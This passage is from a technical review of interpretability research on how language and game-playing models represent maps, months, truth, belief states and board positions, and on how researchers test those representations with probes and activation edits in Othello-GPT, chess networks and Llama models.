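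More surprisingly, the theory predicts that the months should still form a circle without data on which months tend to appear together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by altering the Wikipedia counts so that months appeared together only as often as chance would predict. The vectors still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. (The analysis left out "May" because of its other meanings.) Karkada and colleagues attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with "December" than with "August", so these words can provide the missing information about the order of the months. A vocabulary of only the 12 months and 10 seasonal words still produced the circle, but replacing the seasonal words with the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

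To model this, they suppose that word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ and is more common near it:

P(i at time t) = P(i) · [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

Averaging the product of two such probabilities over the year gives P(i)P(j) times a factor that depends only on tᵢ − tⱼ. The symmetry then comes from a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects many words at once. A map could arise in the same way from words that never name a location. *World Properties without World Models* found that, for many individual words, similarity to a place name correlated with the place's latitude or longitude, with correlations of up to 0.45.

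The proofs cover only word vectors, which stay the same in every context. Karkada and colleagues have no theory of how a transformer adjusts these vectors to context, although it evidently does. In Gemma, the months formed a better circle in later layers when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month. The theory therefore explains why fixed vectors already contain a rough map, but not why the map is much better in Llama-2's best layer than in its input table.

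*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) comes closer to testing this in a language model. After a model was trained on descriptions of how places relate to their surroundings, a probe could use its activations to predict the absolute coordinates of places outside the probe's training data. A model can evidently learn a map from local relations. But the probe was nonlinear, so the result doesn't test whether coordinates should be readable by a weighted sum of activations.

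### Better maps in larger models

In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) trained linear probes on ten families of models to predict the locations of Gurnee and Tegmark's world places. Probes on even tiny models produced a recognisable map, and R² rose consistently with model size within families. Design and training data also mattered. BERT-Large, with 336 million weights, did as well as a Pythia model three times its size, while the multilingual XLM-R did worse than comparable models.

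Larger models have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more entries to use. To check whether this explained why scores improved with model size, Godey and colleagues joined each activation to a copy of itself, and the scores fell slightly. This is a weak control because a copy doubles the number of entries without adding any new direction for the probe to use. Untrained networks of each size would have been a better comparison.

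The Pythia models all trained on the same collection of text, so they saw the same word counts. The symmetry theory can still fit the trend if small networks have room only for the slowest waves and larger ones add finer detail. Liétard and colleagues had suggested instead that larger models learn more complicated statistics than pair counts. Comparing models by size alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Godey and colleagues compared only finished models, so their study doesn't show when a map forms during training.

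Probes were somewhat more accurate for countries whose names appeared more often in a sample of the training text. A place's population made no difference. Errors fell on every continent as models grew, but they became more unequal, because they shrank by a larger proportion for places that probes already located well. Any theory in which models learn maps from text would predict better maps of places that people write about more.

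### Truth as a clue to the next statement

Distance can't explain a truth direction, because true statements can be about any subject. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) instead start by assuming that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model can then use a writer's claim that the moon landing was a hoax to better predict what that writer will say next about the shape of the Earth.

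Their evidence that real text has this property comes from 2,913 news articles. Annotators had labelled about 2.1% of the events in them "certainly false", and two such events occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But the label records whether the text presents an event as having happened, so the event in "The talks did not take place" counts as certainly false even if the sentence is true. The figures therefore show that denials cluster together, whereas the theory is about false statements.

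Ravfogel and colleagues built artificial data with the property they wanted. Each sequence has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Once a network has memorised the facts, working out which kind of sequence it is reading lowers its average loss on the last token by

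−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

if there are very many possible attributes. With base-2 logarithms, this is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The network can work this out by comparing the attribute it expects with the one it sees. In the simplest version, a single attention layer adds up four terms from the first two tokens:

(attribute expected from the subject) − (attribute seen) + (subject expected from the attribute) − (subject seen)

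For "France, Paris" the sum is Paris − Paris + France − France, which cancels to zero. For "France, Rome" it is Paris − Rome + Italy − France, where no terms cancel, so the residual stream has a larger norm after a false pair.

A linear probe can't detect that difference in length directly, because the leftover terms are different for every false pair. But transformers include a step called layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length. Suppose the stream also contains two entries of 1, one for the current token and one for its position, and each of the four leftover terms has size ½. The squared length is then 2 for a true pair and 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3 for a false one. After rescaling to length 1, the position entry is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for every true pair and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for every false one, and a linear probe can separate these values. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that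 in this model, true and false pairs are linearly separable at the attribute token only with normalisation. The rescaling also makes the network more confident in its next prediction after a true pair, which is how the signal reduces the loss.

They then trained one-layer networks in full on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with 99% of the sequences true. The networks memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. Truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the networks stopped predicting the correct second attribute after a false first one. Small transformers trained on English sentences with the same pairing showed the same two phases. But each network learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiments don't explain why truth probes on large models can transfer from statements about numbers to statements about Spanish.

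The mechanism also doesn't explain negation. It detects whether a subject and an attribute belong together, and France and Paris belong together even in "Paris is not in France." Its output looks more like the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark suspected in early layers than like the later direction that works for negated statements.

### Truth during the training of Pythia

EleutherAI trained the Pythia models and released copies saved during training. Ravfogel and colleagues tested copies of the 6.9-billion-weight model by giving them factual statements to complete, each preceded by statements that were either all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed the final statement correctly, and how accurately a linear probe could classify the preceding text as true or false.

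| Training step | Final statement completed correctly | AUROC of the truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The probe improves alongside memorisation, not after it. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this happens because a real model keeps being trained on new facts, so different facts are in different phases. This explanation may be right, but it makes the two-phase prediction hard to test. In Pythia, the separation builds up gradually over many layers, and the researchers found no sign that layer normalisation creates it, so the mechanism has support only in small networks.

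The more general assumption, that false statements tend to occur together, has better support. When Llama-3-8B completed a sentence about which language someone speaks, the correct answer was about 4.6 times as probable after true sentences as after two false ones. The model may have learned that false statements occur together, or it may just have been continuing a pattern of wrong answers.

### Truthful and untruthful personas

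*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proposed that models learn to recognise kinds of author. No source is right about everything, but encyclopedias and serious newspapers share a style and make many of the same claims, so a model can group them into one "truthful persona". It can then treat a new claim as more likely to be true if that sort of author would make it.

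In one test, Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, answered questions about common misconceptions. A linear probe could predict whether an answer would be truthful from the model's activations for the question alone, with an F1 score of about 65%. The score was above chance but not high, and the wording of a question can reveal that it is a trick question.

They also trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of the questions. On other, factually unrelated questions, the share of answers rated truthful rose from 39% to 74% with an automatic judge and from 32% to 58% with human judges. Training on false answers lowered these shares to 10% and 7%, respectively. Training on ordinary trivia brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. The model might have learned a shortcut, since "no" is often the right answer in this dataset. On misconceptions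 from a different dataset, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

Joshi and colleagues varied the training data directly, using made-up arithmetic. Each operation had a true and a false meaning, so "3 op 2" might equal 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one, and each equation began with its author's name. In one version of the data, some authors were nearly always right and others nearly always wrong. In the other, each author was right about different operations. Both versions contained the true meaning of every operation, but the network reliably gave true answers for a truthful author on an operation it had never seen that author use only when trained on the first version. When trained on the second, it gave false answers even for an author who had been right about everything so far, because the most similar author in its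 training data was wrong about the new operation.

In the first version, probes could decode both the true and the false answer from the activations just before the network replied, regardless of the author. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the network computes both answers, then selects one according to the persona. The evidence comes only from a four-layer network that received each author's name as a token, whereas a language model has to infer the author from the text.

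The two theories of truth are compatible but make different predictions. If personas depend on style, they can't explain why probes work on template statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", where the true and false versions share the same style. The model has to compare the statement with what it has learned, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' mechanism. Popular misconceptions are harder for that mechanism, because it treats the most frequent attribute in the training data as true. A persona could help a model reject a common claim that reliable sources deny. Alpaca's improvement on questions about misconceptions is some evidence for this.

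### Belief states

Board-game state needs a different theory, because it depends on the whole sequence of moves. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, assume that a process with hidden states generates the training data. Someone who knows the rules of the process but sees only its tokens can make the best possible predictions by keeping a belief state, which gives a probability for each hidden state, and updating it after every token.

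One example repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. The hidden state is the current place in the pattern. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point and sees 1, 0, 0 should update their belief about the hidden state as follows.

| Digits seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
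| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After the first 1, for example, it seems to the observer that the digit could be either the fixed 1 or a random digit. A random digit is 1 only half the time, so the fixed 1 is twice as probable.

The observers in the first and third rows make the same prediction for the next digit but hold different beliefs. After another 0, the observer in the third row is certain that a 1 comes next, whereas the observer in the first row gives it a probability of only 2/3. The theory therefore predicts that a network will keep information it doesn't need to predict the next token.

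Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on two other processes. The first has three hidden states, and its possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear regression from the final activations, which have 64 entries, reproduced the fractal. When they fitted the regression on only 20% of the data, it still reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs between inputs, the shape collapsed to a point, so the regression can't produce the fractal from just any activations. The fit improved gradually during training as the network's predictions improved.

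The second process produces two random digits and then 1 if they differ or 0 if they match. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. No single layer contained the full arrangement of these states, but all the layers together did. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, compared with 31% for differences in next-digit predictions. This result is less secure than the first because the probe fits only 36 points using several hundred activation values, and the shuffling and hold-out controls apply to the first process.

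If the result holds up, though, pair counts can't explain it. Any two digits in the second process are uncorrelated, so a theory based only on how often pairs of tokens occur together would predict no structure. Flips in Othello likewise depend on combinations of several moves.

The theory explains why the information should be present better than it explains why the representation should be linear. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Researchers have observed that trained networks do represent them linearly, but this does not follow from the theory.

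In Othello and chess, the moves fully determine the position, so the belief state is the current board. Shai and colleagues argue that this is why networks trained on games represent boards. But their method gives every possible position its own dimension, and each Othello-GPT activation has only 512 entries, far fewer than the number of possible positions. The network must therefore compress the belief state, and the theory doesn't explain how. Nobody could have used it to predict that Othello-GPT would store each square separately, or that it would use "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

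*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes later work that suggests one form of compression. When several independent hidden processes generate the data together, a transformer learns a separate belief state for each, in nearly perpendicular parts of its activations. The squares of a board might be a similar case, although they are far from independent. The paper also criticizes the original experiments as purely synthetic, because one small process generates the entire toy language. Shai and colleagues' processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens. For ordinary text, nobody can compute the correct belief state to compare with the activations.

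## Changing the representation and measuring the output

Theories of training can explain why a network's activations contain a board, a map or a truth direction, but not whether its later layers use that information. Researchers test this with interventions, in which they change an activation partway through a run and let the remaining layers compute the output from the changed version. The input stays the same, so any difference in the output comes from that change.

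A network may use a property even if editing its representation has no effect, because other tokens may hold a second copy of the information or later layers may restore the original value. An edit that does change the output also has several possible explanations. It may have also changed a correlated property. It may have directly made one answer more likely, bypassing the computation that normally produces it, which is a particular concern when there are only two possible answers. Or it may have moved the activation so far from its usual values that the network stopped working properly.

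### Changing one square in Othello

Li and colleagues gave Othello-GPT a partial game, picked one square and chose a new state for it, such as a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. They then adjusted the activation for the latest move until their nonlinear probe reported the new board. Each adjustment was a step of gradient descent:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here x is the activation, L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board, and α sets the size of the step. This is the same procedure used to train networks, except that it changes the activation instead of the weights.

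Editing the activations after only one layer was not enough. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the colour of the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and the next layer restored the original colour. This makes sense because attention keeps copying information from the activations for earlier moves, which the edit doesn't change. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit after every layer up to the last, and the change persisted. Starting after the fourth layer worked best, because earlier layers don't yet contain a reliable representation of the board, and a later start leaves the network too few layers to work out the new legal moves.

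Li and colleagues compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves and counted both wrong moves and missing ones. Suppose the legal moves are C4, D3 and F5, and the network's top three are C4, D3 and B2. B2 is wrong and F5 is missing, so the error is 2. Because the two lists have the same length, each wrong move leaves one legal move missing and adds 2 to the error.

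On 1,000 positions that can arise in play, the edited network's average error was 0.12, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions when scored against the edited boards. This means the edited network had about one wrong move in every 17 positions, while the unedited one had more than one per position. On 1,000 other positions, which no legal game can reach, the error was 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. These positions can't have appeared in training, so a memorised list of positions and their legal moves would not have helped.

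This is strong evidence because the effect of changing a disc depends on the rest of the board. Turning E6 black may make D3 legal in one position and F7 in another. An edit that only made certain moves more probable could not produce both effects. The result also answers part of the objection to nonlinear probes. Edits that only exploited quirks of the probe would have changed the probe's output without changing the network's moves to match.

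Li and colleagues also edited the network's representation of each square in turn and measured how much this lowered the probability of the network's top move. In the copy trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. When a move trapped several discs in a row, only the disc next to the new one mattered. This is consistent with the rules of Othello, because if a disc further along the line changes colour, it can close the line itself and the move is still legal. When a move trapped discs along two lines, changing one line made little difference, because the other still made the move legal. In the copy trained on human games, many other squares mattered too, which is expected if strong players' moves depend on the whole position.

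### Adding a vector

Nanda and colleagues had found linear directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty", so they could edit the model's representation of the board by adding vectors instead of using gradient descent. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction. The table gives the average number of errors per position, counted in the same way.

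| Edit | No edit | Gradient descent | Adding or subtracting a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc's owner after move 30 | 1.99 | | 0.11 |
| Subtract "flipped" from a disc just turned over | 1.69 | | 0.49 |

Adding one fixed vector works at least as well as the more complex method, which supports the labels "mine" and "yours". A probe with a hidden layer could have found a complicated way to recover the network's board, but this is much less likely with a single fixed vector. The "flipped" direction also has a clear but less reliable effect.

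Late in the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. The network may use a shortcut when the board is nearly full, since most empty squares are then legal moves. But editing the board representation still changed the predictions as expected, so the network was still using it. An intervention like this can show that a network uses a representation, but not that it uses only that one.

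Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that information from earlier layers may remain in the residual stream, or that the network may repair its own computation after an edit, as some language models do.

### Deleting a chess piece

Karvonen tested 5,000 chess positions. In each, he found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's "my pawn on c2" vector from the residual stream. The written record of the game still included the pawn. He then sampled five moves from the network and checked whether they were legal on a board without the pawn.

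| Network | Moves legal without the piece | Moves legal on the real board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 40.5% | 99.9% |
| 16 layers, edited | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 41.0% | 99.8% |
| 8 layers, edited | 90.4% | 81.8% |

The rise from 40.5% to 92.0% does not by itself show that the edit changed a representation of the board. Most of the unedited network's failures came from moving the deleted piece, and an edit that only discouraged moves from c2 would also fix these. The last column is better evidence. Of the edited network's moves, 92.0% were legal without the piece, but only 85.4% were legal on the real board. At least 6.6% of its moves were therefore legal only because the piece was gone, such as moving a queen onto the square where the pawn still stood on the real board, so the network had evidently begun to treat that square as empty.

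The edits were less precise in chess than in Othello. About 8% of the network's moves were illegal on the edited board, compared with 0.1% normally, and deleting one pawn made the other pawns harder to detect with the probes. The result may not hold for all chess networks, since Balogh and Jelasity found little evidence that most of their networks used the board state that probes could read from them.

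### Raising and lowering chess skill

Karvonen also tried to change how well the networks played. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak players, and added the resulting skill vector to the activations at every character of the game record. He made a second version of the vector from the weights of his skill probe. The edited networks played 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish, a chess program, at its weakest setting.

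| Network and starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% won | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Almost any damage to a network should make it lose more games, so the last column is weak evidence by itself. Karvonen kept the edits small enough that over 98% of moves remained legal, which rules out the crudest kind of damage. Larger edits produced illegal moves and random characters. The gains are more convincing because random damage is very unlikely to improve a network's play.

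The pattern also fits the networks' training, since they were trained to predict moves, not to win. A game that starts with twenty random moves looks like one between very weak players, so the most probable continuation is more weak play. Adding the skill vector seems to counteract this. There is less to gain in normal games, possibly because the players in the training data were already stronger on average than the networks.

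### Locating the signal for truth

For truth, Marks and Tegmark first found where in the network to intervene. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements about cities, one labeled TRUE and one labeled FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the same text again with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true, and saved all the activations. Then they repeated the Chicago run many times, each time replacing the activation for one token at one layer with the corresponding activation from the Toronto run. This technique is called activation patching. For each replacement they recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE), where P is the probability the model gives each answer.

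Replacing activations raised this number in three places. The first was the city's name, where the activations presumably encode which city it is. The second was the end of the prompt, where the activations already encode the answer. When Marks and Tegmark converted those activations directly into next-token probabilities, the top tokens were words like "true". The third was the last word of the statement and the full stop after it.

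"Canada" and the full stop are the same in both texts, so any difference between the two runs' activations at this third place must come from what the model has computed about the earlier words. That could be whether the statement is true, or something narrower, such as whether the city and the country go together.

### The normalised indirect effect

Patching shows where the relevant information is but not which direction encodes it. Marks and Tegmark therefore added their probes' directions to the activations at the last word and full stop of false statements, and subtracted them from the same activations in true statements. They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average activation for false statements gave the same probe output as the average activation for true ones. The test statements gave English translations of Spanish words, while most of the directions came from statements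 about cities or numbers.

They measured the result with the normalised indirect effect (NIE). Let PD be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For false statements,

NIE = (PD of false statements after the edit − PD of false statements) / (PD of true statements − PD of false statements)

Suppose PD is 0.6 for true statements and −0.7 for false ones, and the edit raises the PD of false statements to 0.4. The NIE is then (0.4 + 0.7) / (0.6 + 0.7) = 0.85, so the edit has closed 85% of the gap. An NIE of 0 means the edit had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model labels the false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. For edits that push true statements toward FALSE, the two groups swap places in the formula.

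| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger and smaller | mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
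| Larger and smaller | logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Probable and improbable text | mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Probable and improbable text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The three methods classify the translations about equally well, but on the 13B model the mass-mean direction has a far larger effect on the output than the other two. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its direction affects the output. The logistic regression direction probably has less effect partly because adding it to an activation also changes other features.

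Part of the mass-mean probe's advantage may also come from how the edits are scaled. Each edit is scaled to raise its own probe's score by the gap between the average scores of true and false statements. For the mass-mean probe, the edit is the difference between the average representations of true and false statements. For logistic regression, it is only the part of that difference along the probe's weights. If the two directions are 60 degrees apart, the logistic regression edit is half as long as the mass-mean edit. Comparing edits of equal length would show how much of the advantage comes from the mass-mean probe's direction.

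The row for probable text is the most puzzling. Its directions come from the control passages, which contain no true or false claims, yet the mass-mean direction has NIEs of 0.70 and 0.54 on the 13B model. In one case this is well above the NIE for the truth direction from number comparisons, and in the other it is about equal. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and probability are so closely correlated in the translations, but they list the result as an open question.

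This result makes 0 too low a baseline for the truth directions on these statements. The directions from city statements still do better than the new baseline, but by much less, scoring 0.85 against 0.70 when turning false into true and 0.97 against 0.54 when turning true into false. In the 70B model, the separation is cleaner only when turning true into false, where truth directions have an NIE of about 1, compared with 0.27 for the mass-mean direction from probable text. Editing negated translations would be a better test, because the true ones tend to be improbable.

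Marks and Tegmark also couldn't explain why adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones weakened the mass-mean direction on the 13B model, from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. Adding negated statements to the training data had strengthened the direction for cities, and adding the "smaller than" statements had made the probes more accurate on translations.

### Steering towards true answers

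*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, including three of his co-authors on the Othello work, uses similar edits to make models answer questions more truthfully. The method uses questions with answers that people have labelled correct or incorrect to identify attention heads whose activations are related to truthfulness, and to find a direction for each. It then shifts the heads' activations along those directions while the model writes its answer. The researchers applied the method to LLaMA and two models derived from it, Alpaca and Vicuna.

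The method is meant to improve a model's answers, and it can do that even if it is unclear what the directions represent. Marks and Tegmark point out that a correct answer to a question is not quite the same as a true statement. They also note that they tested their edits on a different kind of text from the training data, which the earlier study had not done. A shift that improves answers might work by making the model more cautious or more likely to reject a question's premise, and either could help on questions about misconceptions.

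### Cones of truth directions

If adding one direction can switch a model's answer, other directions may be able to do the same. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for sets of up to five perpendicular directions in Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 2 to 14 billion weights. They trained the directions by gradient descent to meet three goals:

- adding the direction to a false statement should make the model answer "Yes"
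- removing it from a true statement should make the model answer "No"
- the model's responses to unrelated instructions should stay nearly the same.

The researchers removed a direction by subtracting the activation's component along it at every layer and token. They also tested 64 random mixtures of the directions in each set, using only positive amounts of each direction. All such mixtures form a cone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that became wrong after removal.

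| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The edits had little effect on unrelated instructions, so they didn't simply break the models. Yu and colleagues measured this effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical, and found averages between 0.026 and 0.045.

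Yu and colleagues conclude that truth occupies several dimensions in these models. But they trained the directions to switch the answer, so the directions' success at switching it is weak evidence about truth. Any direction that controls whether the model replies "yes" or "no" would meet the first two goals. The edits also worked best at the last token of the prompt, where Marks and Tegmark found that activations already encode the answer. When Yu and colleagues let the models reply freely, some switched to words such as "Sí" or "Nein". The directions therefore affect something more general than one English word, but this could still be a general tendency to agree or disagree.

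They also report that only the first direction in each set overlaps with the usual truth direction, which is the difference between the averages for true and false statements. The cosine similarity is roughly 0.1 to 0.2 in Gemma-2-9B for that first direction and a few billionths for the others. Unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have similarities of around 0.01 or 0.02, so the other directions are almost certainly perpendicular to the usual one because of the search procedure, not the model. This does not affect the finding that several directions are effective.

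### Neurons for places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether Llama-2 uses places and dates by searching for single neurons whose reading or writing direction was close to a probe's. Each neuron, a hidden unit in a layer's multilayer perceptron, reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another. They found several neurons that tracked location or date across different types of name. One neuron in layer 19 of the 7B model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks.

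They then gave the model prompts that named a song, film or book and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so the next token would give the decade. When they held the neuron at different fixed values, the model's most probable decade changed for all three works. The effect is striking for one neuron out of hundreds of thousands, but three famous works are a very small sample.

In another test, the researchers set two place neurons and two date neurons to zero, one at a time, while the model read Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten tokens whose predictions worsened most.

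| Neuron | Where predictions got worse the most | Largest increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Place, layer 20 | climate types, temperatures and dry seasons | 2.11 |
| Place, layer 20 | "Europe", as in a volcano that is one of Europe's tallest | 1.97 |
| Date, layer 18 | mostly titles of albums and songs | 2.25 |
| Date, layer 19 | mostly titles of albums and songs | 1.08 |

An increase of 2.11 means that the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of its previous value. For the place neurons, the affected tokens are what one would expect if the model uses location, since climate depends heavily on latitude. The date neurons are harder to interpret. Removing the layer 19 neuron, which had controlled the decade, mainly hurt the prediction of titles, and only two of its ten worst cases were years. The model may use the date to work out which album a passage is about, or the neuron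 may respond to popular music as well as to dates. The ten worst cases don't show how much the neurons matter on average.

### Moving cities

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited coordinates more directly. They trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). They then used gradient descent, as in the first Othello study, to change the activations so that the probe's prediction moved closer to or further from the city's true location.

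In the first test, the researchers used a separate classifier to predict each city's country from the last layer. Its accuracy rose when they moved GPT-Neo's activations towards the true location, fell when they moved them away, and stayed the same when they added random noise. When they changed Tokyo's represented location to Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not enough to change its answer. The test shows that the edited information reaches the last layer, but not that the model uses it, because the classifier is another probe rather than part of the model.

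In the second test, Chen and colleagues looked at the word GPT-Neo predicted after "is located in the country of". They used 80 gradient steps to edit the layer 12 representation of the last token in the city's name.

| Edit | Change in accuracy | Change in top-five accuracy | Change in the correct country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the true location | +0.18 points | +0.35 points | +0.012 |
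| Away from the true location | −49.6 points | −69.8 points | −9.25 |

Top-five accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right country is among the five most probable words. Chen and colleagues take the drop in the second row as evidence that the model uses the spatial information. They suggest that the gain in the first row is tiny because the model was already performing close to its best. But accuracy in the second row fell by 49.6 points to nearly zero, so the unedited model was right only about half the time. If it used these coordinates to choose the country, correcting them should have fixed some of its wrong answers.

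The two kinds of edit may also have differed greatly in size. With a linear probe and squared error, each step changes the probe's error by a fixed proportion. If that proportion were 5%, then 80 steps towards the true location would reduce an error of 10 degrees to about 0.2, while 80 steps away from it would increase the error to nearly 500 degrees. No place on Earth has such a latitude, and the model has probably never produced such an activation. The collapse could then come from general damage to the activation. Random edits of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

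### Edits outside the normal range

The same problem can affect any intervention. A network's activations on real inputs fill only a small part of the space of possible activations, and training never tests how the network behaves elsewhere. An edit that is too large can make the output worse even if the network doesn't use the property, as Karvonen saw when large edits produced random characters.

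A large edit can also produce a sensible-looking change by a route that the network never normally uses. Suppose a network's output is

max(0, a) + max(0, b − 5)

where a and b both track some property but b stays between 0 and 1 on real inputs. The second term is then always zero, so the network uses only a. A probe could still read the property from b, and a researcher who raised b to 10 would increase the output by 5. Changing b within its normal range would have no effect.

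Activation patching reduces this risk because every replacement comes from a real run. The combination can still be unusual, such as when Toronto's activation is placed at the full stop of a sentence about Chicago. Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean edits also have a natural length, the distance between the average activations for true and false statements. But they add the edit at several consecutive layers, and the additions accumulate in the residual stream, so the total change can be larger than any natural difference.

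The best evidence that an edit did more than damage the network is a result that general damage would be very unlikely to produce. In Othello, changing one disc means the network has to produce a whole new set of legal moves, and it nearly always does, even on impossible boards. The evidence for chess is somewhat weaker, although damage can't easily explain moves into vacated squares or higher win rates. For truth, the edits only have to switch the output between two answers, and plausibility accounts for an unknown share of the effect. The evidence is weakest for geography, where the edits that moved cities to the right place made almost no difference. A test closer to the Othello experiments would change a town's represented location and then check several consequences, such as its country, climate, time zone and distance from other towns.

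## Which components compute and store the state

Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes its moves, so the network uses that representation. Researchers study individual attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons in each layer to find out how the network builds the representation from a list of moves.

Linear directions make this much easier. Because the residual stream is a running total, a linear probe's score is a sum with one term for each component:

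w·x = w·(table entry) + w·(output of head 1) + w·(output of head 2) + …

The components with large terms are the ones that write the property. A nonlinear probe's score doesn't split up in this way.

### From moves to occupied squares

Which squares are empty depends only on which tokens have appeared. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy this information from earlier moves. For each earlier move, a head multiplies the token's embedding by two weight matrices and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. For example, the vector added for A4 points almost directly opposite to the probe's direction for "A4 is empty". Over the 60 squares, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite.

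Before this attention step, the activation contains only the latest move and its place in the game, and a probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy. Immediately after the step, the probe's accuracy was 98.9%.

Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. The first layer can therefore record who placed each disc and where. This gives the board without flips that Garg used as a baseline, so only the flips remain to be applied.

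Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, isolated the effect of a single flip. They found 1,000 positions where the move played turned over exactly one disc, and for each they chose another legal move that left that disc alone. After layer 5, the probe's score for that disc's owner differed by about 14 between the two moves, which is enough to take a probability from 0.1% to 99.9%. (Layer 5 is the sixth of the eight layers, because these studies count from 0.)

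### One neuron's rule

In a 2024 post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin and colleagues traced disc flips to individual neurons. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes one of them, neuron 421 in layer 1. If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are both occupied, this neuron pushes the representations of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

Suppose that black has just played A4. White moves next, so black discs now count as "theirs" and white discs as "mine".

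| B4, C4, D4 before the move | Flipped on this line | Correct states afterwards | Effect of the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
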